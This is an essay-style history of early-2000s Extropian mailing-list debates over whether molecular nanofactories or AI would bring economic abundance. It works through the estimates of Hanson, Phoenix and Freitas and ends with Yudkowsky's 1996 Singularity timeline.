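Bradbury was more optimistic about assemblers than Hanson, but he too expected a shortage of designs. On the day Fabulich's message appeared, Bradbury wrote in another thread that nanotech designs "will not fall out of the sky" and would take many people a lot of work.

He thought the rich would hire large teams to design nanotech versions of Bill Gates's house or Larry Ellison's sailboat. A few tens of thousands of ordinary people could pool their money to commission an open design, and each could "grow" a house or boat from it over a few years. In 2000 such a design would have been worthless to them because they couldn't have afforded to build it. With nanotechnology, even without AI, they could own something they could never have had before, as long as they all accepted the same design.

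Yudkowsky suggested that people might also have to do some of the assembly. At first, a group of "nanoengineers" might painstakingly assemble anything more complicated than plain diamond and watch for errors, with automation coming later. He guessed that the first materials would cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, too much for anything except tiny computers, and that prices would then fall about tenfold a year.

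At that rate, a material that starts at a thousand dollars a gram would take six years to reach a dollar a kilogram, and one that starts at a million dollars a gram would take nine. Yudkowsky called this gradual, which it is compared with everything dropping to a dollar a kilogram overnight, but it would still be extraordinarily fast for an industrial price. Hanson replied that a gradual arrival was already a popular forecast among nanotechnology specialists at the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds research.

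Bradbury agreed that the effect would be gradual but doubted the starting prices, since even gold and the enzymes used in biotechnology don't cost millions of dollars a gram. Buyers can get the same computing power from many ordinary computers, so a nanocomputer can't cost much more than those would. He worried more that there would be too few engineers. One forecast put diamond-like assembly in 2010, which meant that the engineers who would run it were just entering high school, and he doubted that thousands of them were planning such a career. Eight years after *Nanosystems* was published, nobody had yet produced an atom-by-atom design for the nanocomputer it described.

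Later that month Bradbury and Hanson discussed a bet on how fast the hardware would come. To win the Feynman Prize, somebody had to make 32 copies of a robot arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide, and 32 copies of a device for adding numbers that fits inside a cube 50 nanometres wide. Hanson had offered to sell, at 30%, a claim that would pay out if somebody won by 2010, which nobody did. Bradbury had just suggested that a win might be three or four years away, but he wanted to check first whether the prize could be split, because he was much less hopeful about the arm than about the adder.

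Hanson accepted the physics despite his doubts about timing. Years later, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, he wrote that Drexler was "absolutely right" that physical law allows a full nanotech manufacturing capacity, but criticised Drexler's social reasoning.

### How much cheap factories would be worth

Suppose the machines work and somebody has designed the products. Hanson still thought the gain would be modest, and his reason was economic. Paul Hughes, another list member, had worried that the first company to build an assembler would dominate the economy and become the world's first trillion-dollar company. Bradbury told him to ask Hanson what fraction of the economy manufacturing really was. Half an hour later Hanson supplied an estimate, and the next day he gave it to Fabulich as well. It rests on income shares, the fractions of national income paid to each input. Hanson reasoned as follows:

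1. Nanotechnology is physical capital for manufacturing, which means factory equipment.
2. Manufacturing is about 17% of the US economy.
3. All forms of capital other than people's skills receive about 30% of income, and physical capital receives perhaps 20%.
4. Physical capital for manufacturing therefore receives about 20% of 17%, or roughly 3.5% of income.
5. Making that equipment free would be worth about as much as one year's economic growth.

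He added that cheaper labour in manufacturing would be "a bigger deal", and that cheaper labour in every industry, from AI or from copies of human minds running on computers, would be "a huge deal".

The fourth step assumes that the same share of income goes to equipment in manufacturing as in the rest of the economy. Factories probably use more equipment than law firms, and Hanson had used a higher figure in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), which put manufacturing at about 15% of GDP and its physical capital at about 5%. The difference hardly affects his argument.

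That essay also explains why he counted only the equipment. Besides controlling atoms, a factory that turns any design into a finished product has to check quality, deal with waste and recover from errors without human help, which Hanson thought would take AI far beyond anything that existed. He suspected futurists of a general bias towards self-sufficiency. People became rich by specialising and trading across the world, but a home factory supplied with only a few chemicals and a design would have to do without nearly all of those specialists.

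Clark thought Hanson had left out most of the economy. In a reply that Hanson quoted, he wrote that farming is "just more manufacturing to Nanotechnology" and belongs in the total. He also counted construction and most transport, since there is little point in moving goods that people can make where they need them. He included plumbers and mechanics, because anyone with a broken machine could make a new one, and even waiters.

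Hanson answered that Clark's "Nanotechnology" must be much better than his own "nanotech". Clark's version made table-ready food from atoms, gave haircuts and built dams, while Hanson's was only a set of very precise factories that people would still have to learn to use. Hanson wrote that if Santa is handing out presents, one might as well ask for the better one. Clark replied that a machine able to build another like itself would change the world for ever. Hanson then allowed for a factory that could largely copy itself and make simple computers and machine tools, but said this was still only "nanotech".

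Other members thought Clark had gone too far with services. Geoff Tillman wrote that people hire others partly because they can't be bothered to do a job themselves, and that waiters, bartenders and pool boys would be in greater demand if everyone had money to spare. Lorrey agreed and extended the argument to handmade goods. He predicted that basic cars, houses and vat-grown beef would cost almost nothing, while people would pay real money for versions made or raised by hand.

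### The gain from making one input free

Nobody in the thread turned these shares into a gain in living standards, but the calculation is short. Suppose every product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so that a house always takes the same mix of labour, equipment and materials. If an input that accounts for a share s of all costs becomes free, the cost of everything falls from 1 to 1 − s, and

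output per dollar = 1/(1 − s) times what it was before.

| What becomes free | Share of all costs | Output per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Factory equipment, at Hanson's July 2000 figure | 3.5% | 1.04 times |
| Factory equipment, at the figure in *Dreams of Autarky* | 5% | 1.05 times |
| All of manufacturing, including its labour | 17% | 1.20 times |
| Physical capital in every industry | 20% | 1.25 times |
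| Labour in every industry | 70% | 3.33 times |

The last row uses the 70% left after subtracting Hanson's 30% for all other kinds of capital. Even if labour were free, people would be only about three times as rich in this calculation, because land, buildings and machines would cost as much as before.

The size of the gain depends more on which costs disappear than on which industries are counted, though Clark and Hanson seemed to be arguing about the industries. Suppose, for illustration, that farming, transport, construction and repair came to another 17% of the economy, as large as manufacturing. If only the equipment becomes free, adding them raises the gain from 1.04 to 1.07. If everything in these industries and manufacturing becomes free, including the labour, the gain is 1.5. To get the larger figure, Clark needed machines that could drive, farm, build and repair without supervision,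 which is what Hanson meant by AI.

### What the calculation leaves out

Any estimate based on income shares counts only what people already buy, at current prices. In 1940 the world spent almost nothing on computers, so an economist using this method would have found almost no benefit in making computing free. The method also assigns no value to products that only molecular manufacturing could make, such as respirocytes, because no hospital buys them yet. Hanson later allowed for new products in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, where atomic precision alone might bring smaller computers, better sensors and tiny medical implants. A new product that saved someone's life could be worth far more than 3.5% of income to that person.

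Buyers also change what they use when prices change. Clark's example of making a new machine instead of calling a mechanic depends on this, and fixed proportions rule it out. A common alternative in economics assumes that people go on spending the same fraction of their money on each input, and so use a thousand times as much of something that becomes a thousand times cheaper. If the price of an input with share s falls by a factor k, then

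output per dollar = k^s times what it was before.

If the price of factory equipment falls a thousandfold, Hanson's 3.5% share gives a gain of about 1.27-fold, worth seven years of growth at his rate instead of one. The same fall in the cost of labour, with a 70% share, gives a gain of about 126-fold. Easier substitution therefore makes both technologies more valuable, but it helps AI much more. Nobody knows how easily machines could replace other inputs when prices fall this far, and the formula gives absurd results if k grows without limit.

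The largest omission in Hanson's figure is growth. Hanson treats free equipment as a single saving, but machines that copy themselves would keep adding to the stock. In 1996 Clark calculated that a one-cubic-foot machine, doubling once a month, could make something as big as the Earth in about six years.

Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* reports a more practical estimate by Freitas and the nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall. They calculated that mature nanotechnology could replace every building, road, vehicle and factory in the United States in a week. That capital is worth roughly $80 trillion, so a year's output at that rate would be worth about $4 quadrillion, some 160 times US GDP.

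Hanson's 4% and this 160-fold increase measure different things. Hanson estimated how much people would save on the things they already buy. The larger figure is the value, at today's prices, of everything the machines could physically build. That calculation assumes Americans would pay as much for a fifty-second new motorway system in one year as for the first. It also assumes that the designs, the sites and whatever directs the work are already available. Such machines would help a country enormously if it had just lost its buildings in a war, but much less if it had plenty of buildings and a shortage of nurses.

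Hanson himself took self-copying seriously in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*. In his most radical scenario, a local factory copies itself in much less than a year, which could give its first owner a sudden commercial or military advantage. But he thought such a factory would be very hard to design. He also expected buyers to keep paying for energy, materials, waste disposal, marketing, regulation and design, even if cheap factories stood idle in most homes.

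The same calculation applies to AI. *Next Big Thing*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes Hanson's view that once machines can do almost everything people do, simple growth models allow the economy to double in a month or less. The number of workers would no longer limit growth, because the economy could build more of them. Cheap factory equipment alone can't have this effect while people still have to design, install and run it.

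Finally, income shares change as technology changes. In *Manufacturing Matters*, Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, sets out the view that manufacturing will become relatively more important as AI takes over services. Hanson's figures give some idea of the effect. If AI made all labour free, only 30% of the original costs would remain, and factory equipment's share of costs would rise from 3.5% to nearly 12%. In the fixed-proportions calculation, making that equipment free would then raise output per dollar by 13%, compared with 4% before AI. The proportional gain from a nanofactory would therefore be about three times as large in an economy that already had AI.

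### Copying machines at ordinary size

While the others argued about nanotechnology and AI, Lorrey claimed that goods could become cheap without nanotechnology. The argument began with an essay by the economist Paul Krugman, written as if looking back from 2096, in which families in poor countries want houses, cars and meat more than computer graphics. Lorrey thought Krugman had underestimated how cheap such goods could become. Hanson called this a "nanosanta scenario" in which every consumer product is as cheap as wheat.

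Lorrey replied that it did not "necessarily require a nanosanta at all". He argued that self-copying factories of ordinary size, along with automated refineries and assembly plants, would be enough to make cars, houses and appliances almost disposable. Manufacturers could produce inflatable houses like air mattresses and let a structural foam harden inside them. Cars could cost as little as bicycles if robots took over 90% of the industry's jobs, which he thought would happen within ten years of an antitrust case against the car workers' union. Small refrigerators, stoves and microwave ovens already cost about $100. He thought the real obstacles for poor countries were expensive energy, missing roads and power lines, high taxes and bad governments.

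Hanson told Lorrey that he was living in more of a fantasy world than Hanson had realised, and ended the conversation. Lorrey answered that the inflation-adjusted prices of consumer goods had been falling for years, and that automation would continue the trend. He had a point, but ordinary mass production, with long production runs and low wages, had made the $100 refrigerator cheap, rather than self-copying machines. Its price shows that goods can become very cheap without nanotechnology, but it is little evidence of whether self-copying factories are possible or how much cheaper they would make things.

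Finney had just reminded the list of a way to test this. In 1995 the computer scientist Nick Szabo had bet $100 that nobody would meet a challenge with Lego robots within ten years. Under the rules Finney quoted, machines weighing less than 100 kilograms in total start in a gymnasium or aircraft hangar with sorted piles of loose parts, and have 60 days to assemble more than 10,000 kilograms of near-copies of themselves. That is about a hundredfold increase, so their total mass would have to double about every nine days. The challenge was easier than Lorrey's proposal because the machines get every part ready-made and only have to put them together.

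A few people were working on such machines. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Matt Moses, a graduate student at the University of New Mexico, designed plastic building blocks from 1999 to 2001 for a machine that could assemble a copy of itself. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* attributes the lack of wider interest to a "giggle factor". People know from experience that a factory is much bigger and more complicated than anything it makes, so a compact machine that makes itself sounds absurd.

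Lorrey thought the goal was closer than that. He wrote that a desktop computer connected to a small milling machine and lathe could reproduce the mill, the lathe and every part of the computer except the chips. The chips are a serious exception, because if the workshops have to buy them, their number can grow only as fast as the chip supply, however quickly each one cuts metal. To make its own chips, a workshop would need a chip plant that it could also copy.

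Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, described this as a problem of closing loops. Every part of a self-copying machine must be made by some process, each process needs equipment, and the machine must be able to make that equipment too. He warned that attempts to make the last 1% of parts, which he called "vitamins", might create more missing pieces than they supply. He thought there might be no solution, though he admitted nobody had a good theory of how complex such a machine must be. The warning also applies to nanofactories, and Szabo's own example was a device for placing molecules.

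If Clark was right, however, size counts against Lorrey in one way. A machine that works with large parts needs more assembly intelligence because it has to cope with scratches, warping and poor fits that a nanofactory would avoid. Greg Burch, a vice president of the Extropy Institute, came close to making this point in the discussion of Krugman's essay. He thought Krugman's biggest mistake was to assume that nobody would solve practical "common sense" robotics within a hundred years. Lorrey's factories would need those robots from the start, while a nanofactory might be able to make many identical products without them.

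## From cheap goods to the end of scarcity, 2003–2008

Even if Clark was right that a nanofactory can do without clever robots, somebody would still have to get from the first molecule-sized tool to a machine big enough to make shoes, and cheap shoes alone would not be abundance. Hanson had complained about the report of a National Science Foundation workshop held in 2000 on the social effects of nanotechnology, and the organisers had invited him to the next one. In November 2003 he returned to the subject in *Social Implications of Nanotech* (Hanson, 2003), asking the Extropians what people now thought.

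He described Drexler's vision as a world of "personal general manufacturing devices" close to home, making most consumer goods from downloaded designs and a few raw materials. His main doubt rested on a version of his 3.5% estimate from 2000. Manufacturing was about 15% of the cost of most consumer goods, he wrote, and equipment was about a third of that, so free equipment would save buyers about 5%. He also thought production lines with no people to fix them might be expensive to design. He pointed out that very low prices depend on the devices standing idle most of the time, as home computers do. If owners keep them busy, buyers have to pay for the equipment.

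Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, answered three days later. His reply is the best argument from these years that factories could bring abundance without general AI, because it never relies on thinking machines.

### Sixty doublings

Phoenix (2003), writing under the same title, started from a practical difficulty. The first molecular factory would be less than a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, and building it with existing tools would be extremely hard. Building two would be almost twice as hard, and building a kilogram of them would be impossible. So the first machine has to make one twice its size, which makes one twice as large again, and so on. Between a cube one micron wide and a cube one metre wide, the volume grows by a factor of

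(1,000,000)³ = 10¹⁸ ≈ 2⁶⁰,

which takes about 60 doublings. The first 30 produce a machine of one cubic millimetre.

At a month per doubling, growing the machine to full size takes five years. Phoenix doubted that anyone would go so slowly. If one company's machine needed two years to reach full size, a competitor could spend a year improving its design, grow its machine in the next year, and finish at the same time. Growing it in one year means doubling about every six days. A machine that can build one twice its own weight in six days can build its own weight in three, so the owner of a finished factory could double its capacity by taking it offline for three days. Owners would expand whenever orders were slack, and most of the time there would be idle capacity, a condition for the low prices Hanson described. Phoenix thought an hour per doubling was plausible too. At that speed, the machine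 would grow from invisible to full size in two and a half days.

Even the five-year schedule would be fast by industrial standards, so the conclusion depends less on speed than on whether the same step can be repeated 60 times. A cubic metre of machinery needs cooling, power and pipes that a speck does not, so engineers might have to redesign the machinery several times as it grows. The blogger selenite0, reviewing Phoenix's detailed paper on a nanofactory, thought the basic design could work, but expected it to need a lot of supporting infrastructure and did not believe it could copy itself as fast as Phoenix claimed. The calculation also starts from a first working machine, so it doesn't predict when that machine will exist.

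Hanson had suggested that personal factories might become common before any could copy themselves, which would make the change less abrupt. Phoenix replied that a factory of this kind could never reach a useful size without copying. Eugen Leitl (2003) agreed, asking how else anyone would get from nanograms an hour to kilotons. Leitl was answering Curt Adams, who expected manufacturers to start by etching tiny machines in large batches, like computer chips. But Adams thought copying was essential for low prices, because nobody builds spare capacity when every machine is costly.

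Clemmensen (2003) argued that copying would follow almost automatically. A factory would fail to reproduce itself only if it couldn't make some part of the plant that made it, which he thought highly unlikely. Szabo's warning about "vitamins", the last few parts that a self-copying machine can't make, is a good reason to be less sure.

### The costs beyond equipment

Phoenix also asked why Hanson counted only the equipment. A machine in the local convenience store that makes whatever customers want would save factory wages, delivery, warehouse rent and the loss on stock that ages before it sells. Suppliers of parts and materials also ship and store goods, so the savings would repeat at each stage of the supply chain. Hanson answered that he had meant only physical capital. Phoenix saw no reason to separate it from the rest, because all the savings come from the same machine and each affects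 the others. For example, a shop with an idle factory nearby almost never needs to order from a distant one.

Phoenix was right about this. On Hanson's own figures, the saving is 15% once labour and other manufacturing costs are eliminated as well, not counting any savings on transport and storage. But the labour costs disappear only if the factory runs itself, and Hanson had asked how much it would cost to design production that does. Phoenix replied that it would have to run itself, because "No one is going to fix a five-micron assembly line." That shows a working nanofactory would need no mechanics, but not that designing one would be affordable.

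Phoenix thought design might even become cheaper, since a firm would not have to retrain workers or retool machines for each product. Hanson objected that those are not design costs, and Phoenix agreed. Phoenix's better argument was that very strong materials and tiny parts allow so many designs that some will be simple, and software could help work those out. For example, a bicycle designer whose material is far stronger than the frame requires can use a clumsy design.

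This argument works for products that can be designed in many different ways. It is much weaker in medicine, where designs have to suit the body. Clemmensen therefore advised Hanson to leave out medical devices. He said that getting from "hardware" such as computers and furniture to "bioware" would take a huge amount of further design.

Ted Kaehler, a computer scientist, had argued that design problems would greatly limit the number of new products. Phoenix thought even a few could be important if they included computers, which are fairly simple products and worth a lot of design effort. He guessed that a nanofactory could build a computer a billion times more powerful than those of 2003, about 60 years ahead of the trend.

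His claims also depended on timing. He wrote that molecular manufacturing would be a very big deal if it arrived suddenly between 2010 and 2015, but no big deal if ordinary progress produced something equivalent around 2050, because everything else would have improved by then.

### Hanson's five scenarios

Hanson wanted economists to be able to study nanotechnology without first settling whether it would work. On 12 November he posted a first attempt, which split Drexler's vision into five assumptions, each added to the ones before. He posted a revised abstract three days later and eventually published the list as *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*. The last column of this table is an addition to his scheme.

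| Scenario | What becomes cheap | What stays costly | Thinking it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision: factories can put some atoms where they want | Some new products, such as small sensors | Nearly everything people already buy | Human designers, as now |
| General plants: one kind of factory makes many kinds of goods | Switching from one product to another | Equipment, labour and transport | Software that turns a design into a production plan |
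| Local production: small general plants in or near homes | Factory labour and delivery | Plant rental, energy, materials, waste disposal, marketing, regulation and design | Finding and fixing faults with almost no human help |
| Over-capacity: the plants usually stand idle | Use of the equipment | All of the above except plant rental | Designers for every new product |
| Self-reproduction: a plant copies itself in much less than a year | The equipment itself, perhaps suddenly | The same as with over-capacity | Designing a machine that can make all its own parts |

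General-purpose plants would not necessarily displace specialised ones, because a specialised machine usually works faster and wastes less, a trade-off Szabo (1994) had stressed in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*. Hanson's precedent for general plants taking over was the general-purpose computer, which displaced most specialised signal processors because makers could produce it in huge numbers and programming one was easier than designing a new device. Phoenix thought the comparison understated his case. Digital computers are bad at imitating analogue ones, but they took over because they could do things that analogue computers couldn't do at all. He expected nanofactories to take over in the same way, by making products such as diamond spacecraft.

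Machine intelligence is easiest to overlook in the third scenario, where Hanson says only that diagnosis and repair must be "almost fully automated". Fixed routines might be enough inside a nanofactory, as Clark and Finney had argued in 2000. But if something unexpected goes wrong at home, the owner needs either a technician or a program with a technician's judgement. Clemmensen suggested that people could avoid part of the problem by doing the final assembly themselves, since they already make complicated products from simple mass-produced ingredients when they cook.

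In the fourth scenario, nearly all the cost of physical goods lies in making the first copy, as with software and music. Hanson thought companies might then sell "lifestyle packages", each giving a customer the right to make a wide range of clothes, furniture, food and cars. The packages would take most of the customer's income, even though each item would cost almost nothing to make. Clemmensen, by contrast, expected that anyone content with free designs could live "for free" and drop out of the economy until they needed a doctor. Leitl thought people would copy the designs regardless of the law, as they already did with music.

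Self-reproduction changes who benefits and how quickly. Hanson thought the size of the advantage would depend on what goods cost just before self-reproducing plants arrived. If general manufacturing plants are already cheap and idle, one that copies itself adds little. How suddenly the advantage came would depend on how fast the plant copied itself, how far ahead its developers were, and whether product designs were ready.

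### A dollar a kilogram

None of the five scenarios included prices, but Freitas (2006) gave some in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*. He assumed that after a 20-year introduction, almost every household in a rich country would own a ten-kilogram nanofactory that cost $4,400 and turned piped gas into a kilogram of goods an hour. If it ran half the time for ten years, it would make about 44,000 kilograms of goods.

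| Cost | Per kilogram | How Freitas arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| The nanofactory | $0.10 | $4,400 spread over 44,000 kilograms |
| Feedstock gas | $0.70 | An optimistic delivered price |
| Taxes, fees, royalties and finance | $0.20 | A minimum, by comparison with taxes and charges in 2005 |
| Total | $1.00 | |

At the time, shoes cost about $100 a kilogram and laptops about $1,000, so such goods could become far cheaper. Bread and meat cost only $3 to $5 a kilogram, because crops and animals already do most of the molecular assembly.

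By Freitas's count, a household of four needs 1,600 kilograms of food and other short-lived goods a year. The nanofactory could make all of that plus 2,800 kilograms of other things, enough for 14 lightweight diamond cars, so one per household would be plenty.

The feedstock price is the weakest of these figures. Propane delivered to a home cost about $0.90 a kilogram in 2005. Acetylene, which designers often prefer for building diamond, would take about $1.85 of electricity per kilogram to make. At that price, finished goods would cost a little over $2 a kilogram, which is still a small fraction of the price of shoes but not much less than the price of bread.

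Freitas also assumed that the law would forbid households to make more nanofactories, because no company would pay to develop a product that destroyed its own market. The manufacturer might build one for $10 and still charge $4,400. The machine accounts for only ten cents of each dollar, so lifting the ban would hardly change the price of a shirt, and the customer needs cheap self-copying much less than the manufacturer does.

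He expected short-lived goods to become five times cheaper and durable goods a hundred times cheaper. In 2005, short-lived goods took 29.0% of American consumer spending, durable goods 12.8% and services 58.2%. The same purchases would therefore cost

29.0/5 + 12.8/100 + 58.2 ≈ 64% of what they did before.

A dollar would buy about 1.56 times as much. This gain is far bigger than Hanson's 5% because Freitas allowed every part of the price of goods to fall, including the costs of farming, shops and labour. But he spread the gain over 20 years, and the American economy gains about as much from ordinary growth in that time.

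Services limit the gain from cheap goods. Freitas assumed that the price of services would keep rising by 4% a year, and calculated that they would eventually take 95.5% of consumer spending. He thought wages might even have to rise to keep people at work once goods were so cheap. *Corporate Cornucopia (2006)*, an essay on the business prospects of nanofactories, likewise expected nanofactories to replace most durable goods but only "some services". Without AI, most of a household's budget would still go to services on Freitas's figures, but he wrote that services would become as cheap as durable goods if AI-run robots made in nanofactories provided them.

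### What stays scarce

A machine that arranges atoms can't turn one element into another. Diamond would be cheap because carbon is abundant, but making a gram of gold would still require a gram of gold atoms. The Foresight Institute's *What sort of abundance will nanotechnology bring?* quotes a calculation Freitas made in 2000 for a desktop refinery that extracts gold atoms from ordinary rock. Gold makes up about three parts in a billion of the Earth's crust, so the refinery would process 16,000 tons of rock a year to collect roughly one troy ounce, worth about $300 at the time. It would use $900,000 worth of electricity. Even if gold cost ten times as much, the electricity would cost 300 times as much as the gold. At $300 an ounce, the refinery could cover its electricity bill only if someone first found or made rock with about 3,000 times the usual concentration of gold.

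Energy might become much cheaper, but people disagreed about how much that would matter. Hanson put energy at 1–2% of US GDP, while Lorrey (2003) multiplied electricity use by its average price and got nearly 3%. Clemmensen pointed out that solar and geothermal power need a lot of equipment for each unit of energy, so cheap equipment would help them most. Hanson's first drafts left energy off the list of remaining costs, but the published version includes it.

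Freitas calculated that thin diamond solar panels on cheap rural land could produce electricity for about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, a hundredth of the usual price. But he expected demand for land to raise land prices, or governments to impose tariffs, which would close much of the gap. Heat from the machinery also sets a physical limit. Freitas estimated that the planet could tolerate only about ten kilograms of active nanomachinery per person without ecological damage.

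Land poses the same problem for houses. Freitas noted that conventional houses already cost only about $1 a kilogram to build, and lighter diamond structures might cut the cost tenfold. Buyers would probably then ask for more rooms and swimming pools, or bid up the best sites.

People's wants grow in other ways too. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, told Freitas that when machines made good clothes affordable in the 1800s, people stopped being satisfied with a single shirt, and fashion followed. A shirt has to be somewhat scarce to stay fashionable. Similarly, Hanson thought that people might pay for the status of having a human serve them even if a machine could do the job equally well. Neither more factories nor more intelligent machines can relieve this sort of scarcity.

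Lorrey asked the list whether nanotechnology could "produce and deliver government". He was joking, but government accounts for a larger share of the economy than the equipment Hanson and Phoenix had been arguing about.

### Who decides what goods cost

Dale Carrico, a critic of futurism, thought that promises of abundance credited machines with outcomes that politics decides. Carrico's *Pragmatic Science, Not Priestly Science* (2007) said that every technological outcome depends on particular disputes, "social struggle", funding, regulation and luck in the laboratory. Carrico's *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007) called it "fundamentally undemocratic" to believe that technology will become god-like or make people so. When the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco defended such hopes, Carrico replied with *Giulio Prisco's Defense of Superlative Nonsense*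 (2007). A later journal article by Carrico listed both "superabundance" and superintelligence among "quasi-theological aspirations", so the objection applies to AI as much as to nanofactories.

Freitas's own figures partly support Carrico. Freitas wrote that even with free energy and materials, goods would cost at least $0.30 a kilogram, and he called this minimum irreducible. But $0.20 of it is taxes, fees, royalties and finance. The other $0.10 comes from charging $4,400 for a machine that might cost $10 to make. Sold at cost, the machine would add a fiftieth of a cent per kilogram. The $0.30 therefore depends almost entirely on guesses about what governments, lenders and manufacturers will do, rather than on physics.

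Phoenix gave Hanson an even simpler example. Diarrhoea was the largest cause of infant death in Venezuela, he wrote, and a few pennies' worth of salt and sugar in clean water, with simple instructions, could generally prevent it. The ingredients are already so cheap that lowering their price would not save those children.

Although politics decides who gets food, the machines could still matter because they would reduce how much a government has to spend to feed everyone. At Freitas's price, the 130 kilograms that a person eats in a year would cost $130, compared with $390 to $650 at the bread and meat prices he quotes. A government that is half-hearted about feeding the poor might do it at the lower price but not at the higher one. Political decisions also can't provide a diamond car for the price of its feedstock until someone invents a nanofactory.

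Some people who promised abundance did consider politics. Phoenix and Treder had written a paper comparing tight and loose control over who could use nanofactories and what users could make with them. Carrico's criticism applies best to predictions that go straight from low production costs to the end of scarcity without considering ownership or law.

### A growth argument in the wrong place

Mike Treder, who ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology with Phoenix, made a different kind of mistake in June 2005. His column for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes at length from Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) had passed on to the list.

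Hanson's essay divides history into periods of steady growth. The number of human hunters doubled about every 225,000 years and the number of farmers about every 900 years, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. He calculated that if the next change resembled the earlier ones, the economy would start doubling every 7 to 16 days. He thought new energy sources or space colonies were unlikely to cause such a change, because people spend only a small part of their budgets on energy and land. Labour accounts for 70% of world income, so he concluded that the most likely cause was machines able to do almost everything people do.

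Treder reports this correctly, naming robotics and AI as Hanson's probable causes. He then says it "fits nicely" with the Center's expectation of an industrial revolution driven by "a powerful blend of machines, robotics, and supercomputer intelligence". By the end of the column, he presents the economic disruption that Hanson feared as a major risk "of the molecular manufacturing revolution", although Hanson's essay doesn't mention molecular manufacturing.

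If Treder meant "molecular manufacturing" to cover the whole blend, including supercomputer intelligence, then his claim doesn't show what the factories would do by themselves. With nanofactories but no intelligent machines, the economy would again have to wait for people to be born and trained, which was the limit Hanson wanted to remove.

The difference shows up clearly in the growth model behind the essay. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson writes output as

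Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including buildings, machines and people's skills. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If technology improves at rate a, population grows at rate n and computers get cheaper at rate p, steady growth is

g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ).

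Hanson chose cautious values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1% and n = 1.5%. He assumed computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. The formula then gives growth of 4.3% a year.

If computers can do any job, a firm that needs another worker can buy one, so labour no longer grows only with the population. In the formula, α falls to zero and its 0.25 moves to γ, which becomes 0.27. The top of the fraction rises because falling computer prices benefit a much larger part of the economy. The bottom shrinks because the economy can reinvest its output in more workers as well as more machines. Together, these changes raise growth to 45% a year.

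The same formula can be used to estimate what nanofactories would do, on the generous assumption that they make equipment prices fall indefinitely at the rate computer prices have fallen. The two nanofactory rows below are new calculations using Hanson's earlier shares for factory equipment and for all physical capital. The other rows are his.

| What changes | Growth per year | Economy doubles in |
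|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Factory equipment (5% share) keeps getting cheaper | about 8% | about 9 years |
| All physical capital (20% share) keeps getting cheaper | about 19% | under 4 years |
| Machines do most work, but some jobs stay human (α = 0.05) | about 31% | 27 months |
| Machines can do all work | 45% | 18 months |

Nanofactories raise growth in this model, and considerably so if they can make every building and vehicle as well as factory equipment. But the prices of what they make can't fall for ever, because goods still need atoms and energy. A single thousandfold fall in the price of factory equipment would roughly double output in the model, and growth would then return to 4.3%.

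Peter McCluskey (2005), a stock-market speculator, expected much the same pattern when he reviewed J. Storrs Hall's book *Nanofuture*. Hall had predicted much higher interest rates, and McCluskey agreed for the period when people were rushing to build the new machines, because investing in them would pay very well. Once the machines were everywhere, he thought, the value of more manufacturing would fall quickly and interest rates would stop rising.

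Hanson later gave a blunter reason in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He wrote that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that the extra capital is of little use without workers to go with it. If so, Phoenix's six-day doubling would speed up a part of the economy that isn't holding back the rest.

Hanson had once doubted that any single technology could speed up growth so much. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that production needs many inputs, including land, energy, skilled labour and regulatory approval, and that whichever improves most slowly becomes a bottleneck. To speed up growth that much, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of investment. When Finney posted the 2004 essay, he asked how Hanson reconciled it with this earlier argument. The essay's figure of 70% suggests an answer,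 since almost every investment uses labour. But the model leaves out regulatory approval and slow experiments, which could still hold back an economy full of machine workers. It also assumes that new machines are ready as soon as somebody pays for them and never wear out.

By 2008 Hanson had compared the two technologies directly in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that even radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was by then less than 10% of US GDP. He called human time and attention "the one permanent shortage in our entire economy", and expected machine minds, probably made by copying human brains into computers, to end it. But wages could then fall too low to live on, so people would need to own some of the new wealth. He thought even a small part of it should be enough to live on comfortably.

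## The argument that AI would come first and build the nanotechnology, 1996–2009

Hanson expected machine minds to transform the economy whatever tools they used. Others thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also invent the tools. If an AI worked out how to build assemblers and what they should make, it would deserve much of the credit for what they produced. Yudkowsky had been putting intelligence first since 1996, and Fabulich made a version of this argument in July 2000, when he called AI the enabling technology for nanotechnology.

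The argument usually combines a forecast that AI would arrive first with a claim that it would build the nanotechnology. Someone can believe one without the other. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both thought a superhuman AI could develop nanotechnology, but at times both expected people to develop it before such an AI existed.

### Beyond the "materialist Utopia"

In November 1996 Yudkowsky wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune* magazine and said that people should be able to repair all decay and design their own bodies. In his letter, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), Yudkowsky answered that people could then redesign their minds too, and think millions of times faster or simply feel happy. He said nanotechnology's "materialist Utopia aspect" mattered less than the "far more powerful intelligence enhancement technologies", which would lead to the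 Singularity, his name for the creation of intelligence greater than human.

He also gave a date. Computers were doubling in power every 18 months. Once computers did the research themselves, he reasoned, each doubling would take 18 months of their own time, and they would be thinking faster after every one. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months.

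Computers' power would therefore become infinite three years after they matched human researchers. He put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of 1996 at 10¹². Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and adding the last three years gives a date of about 2025.

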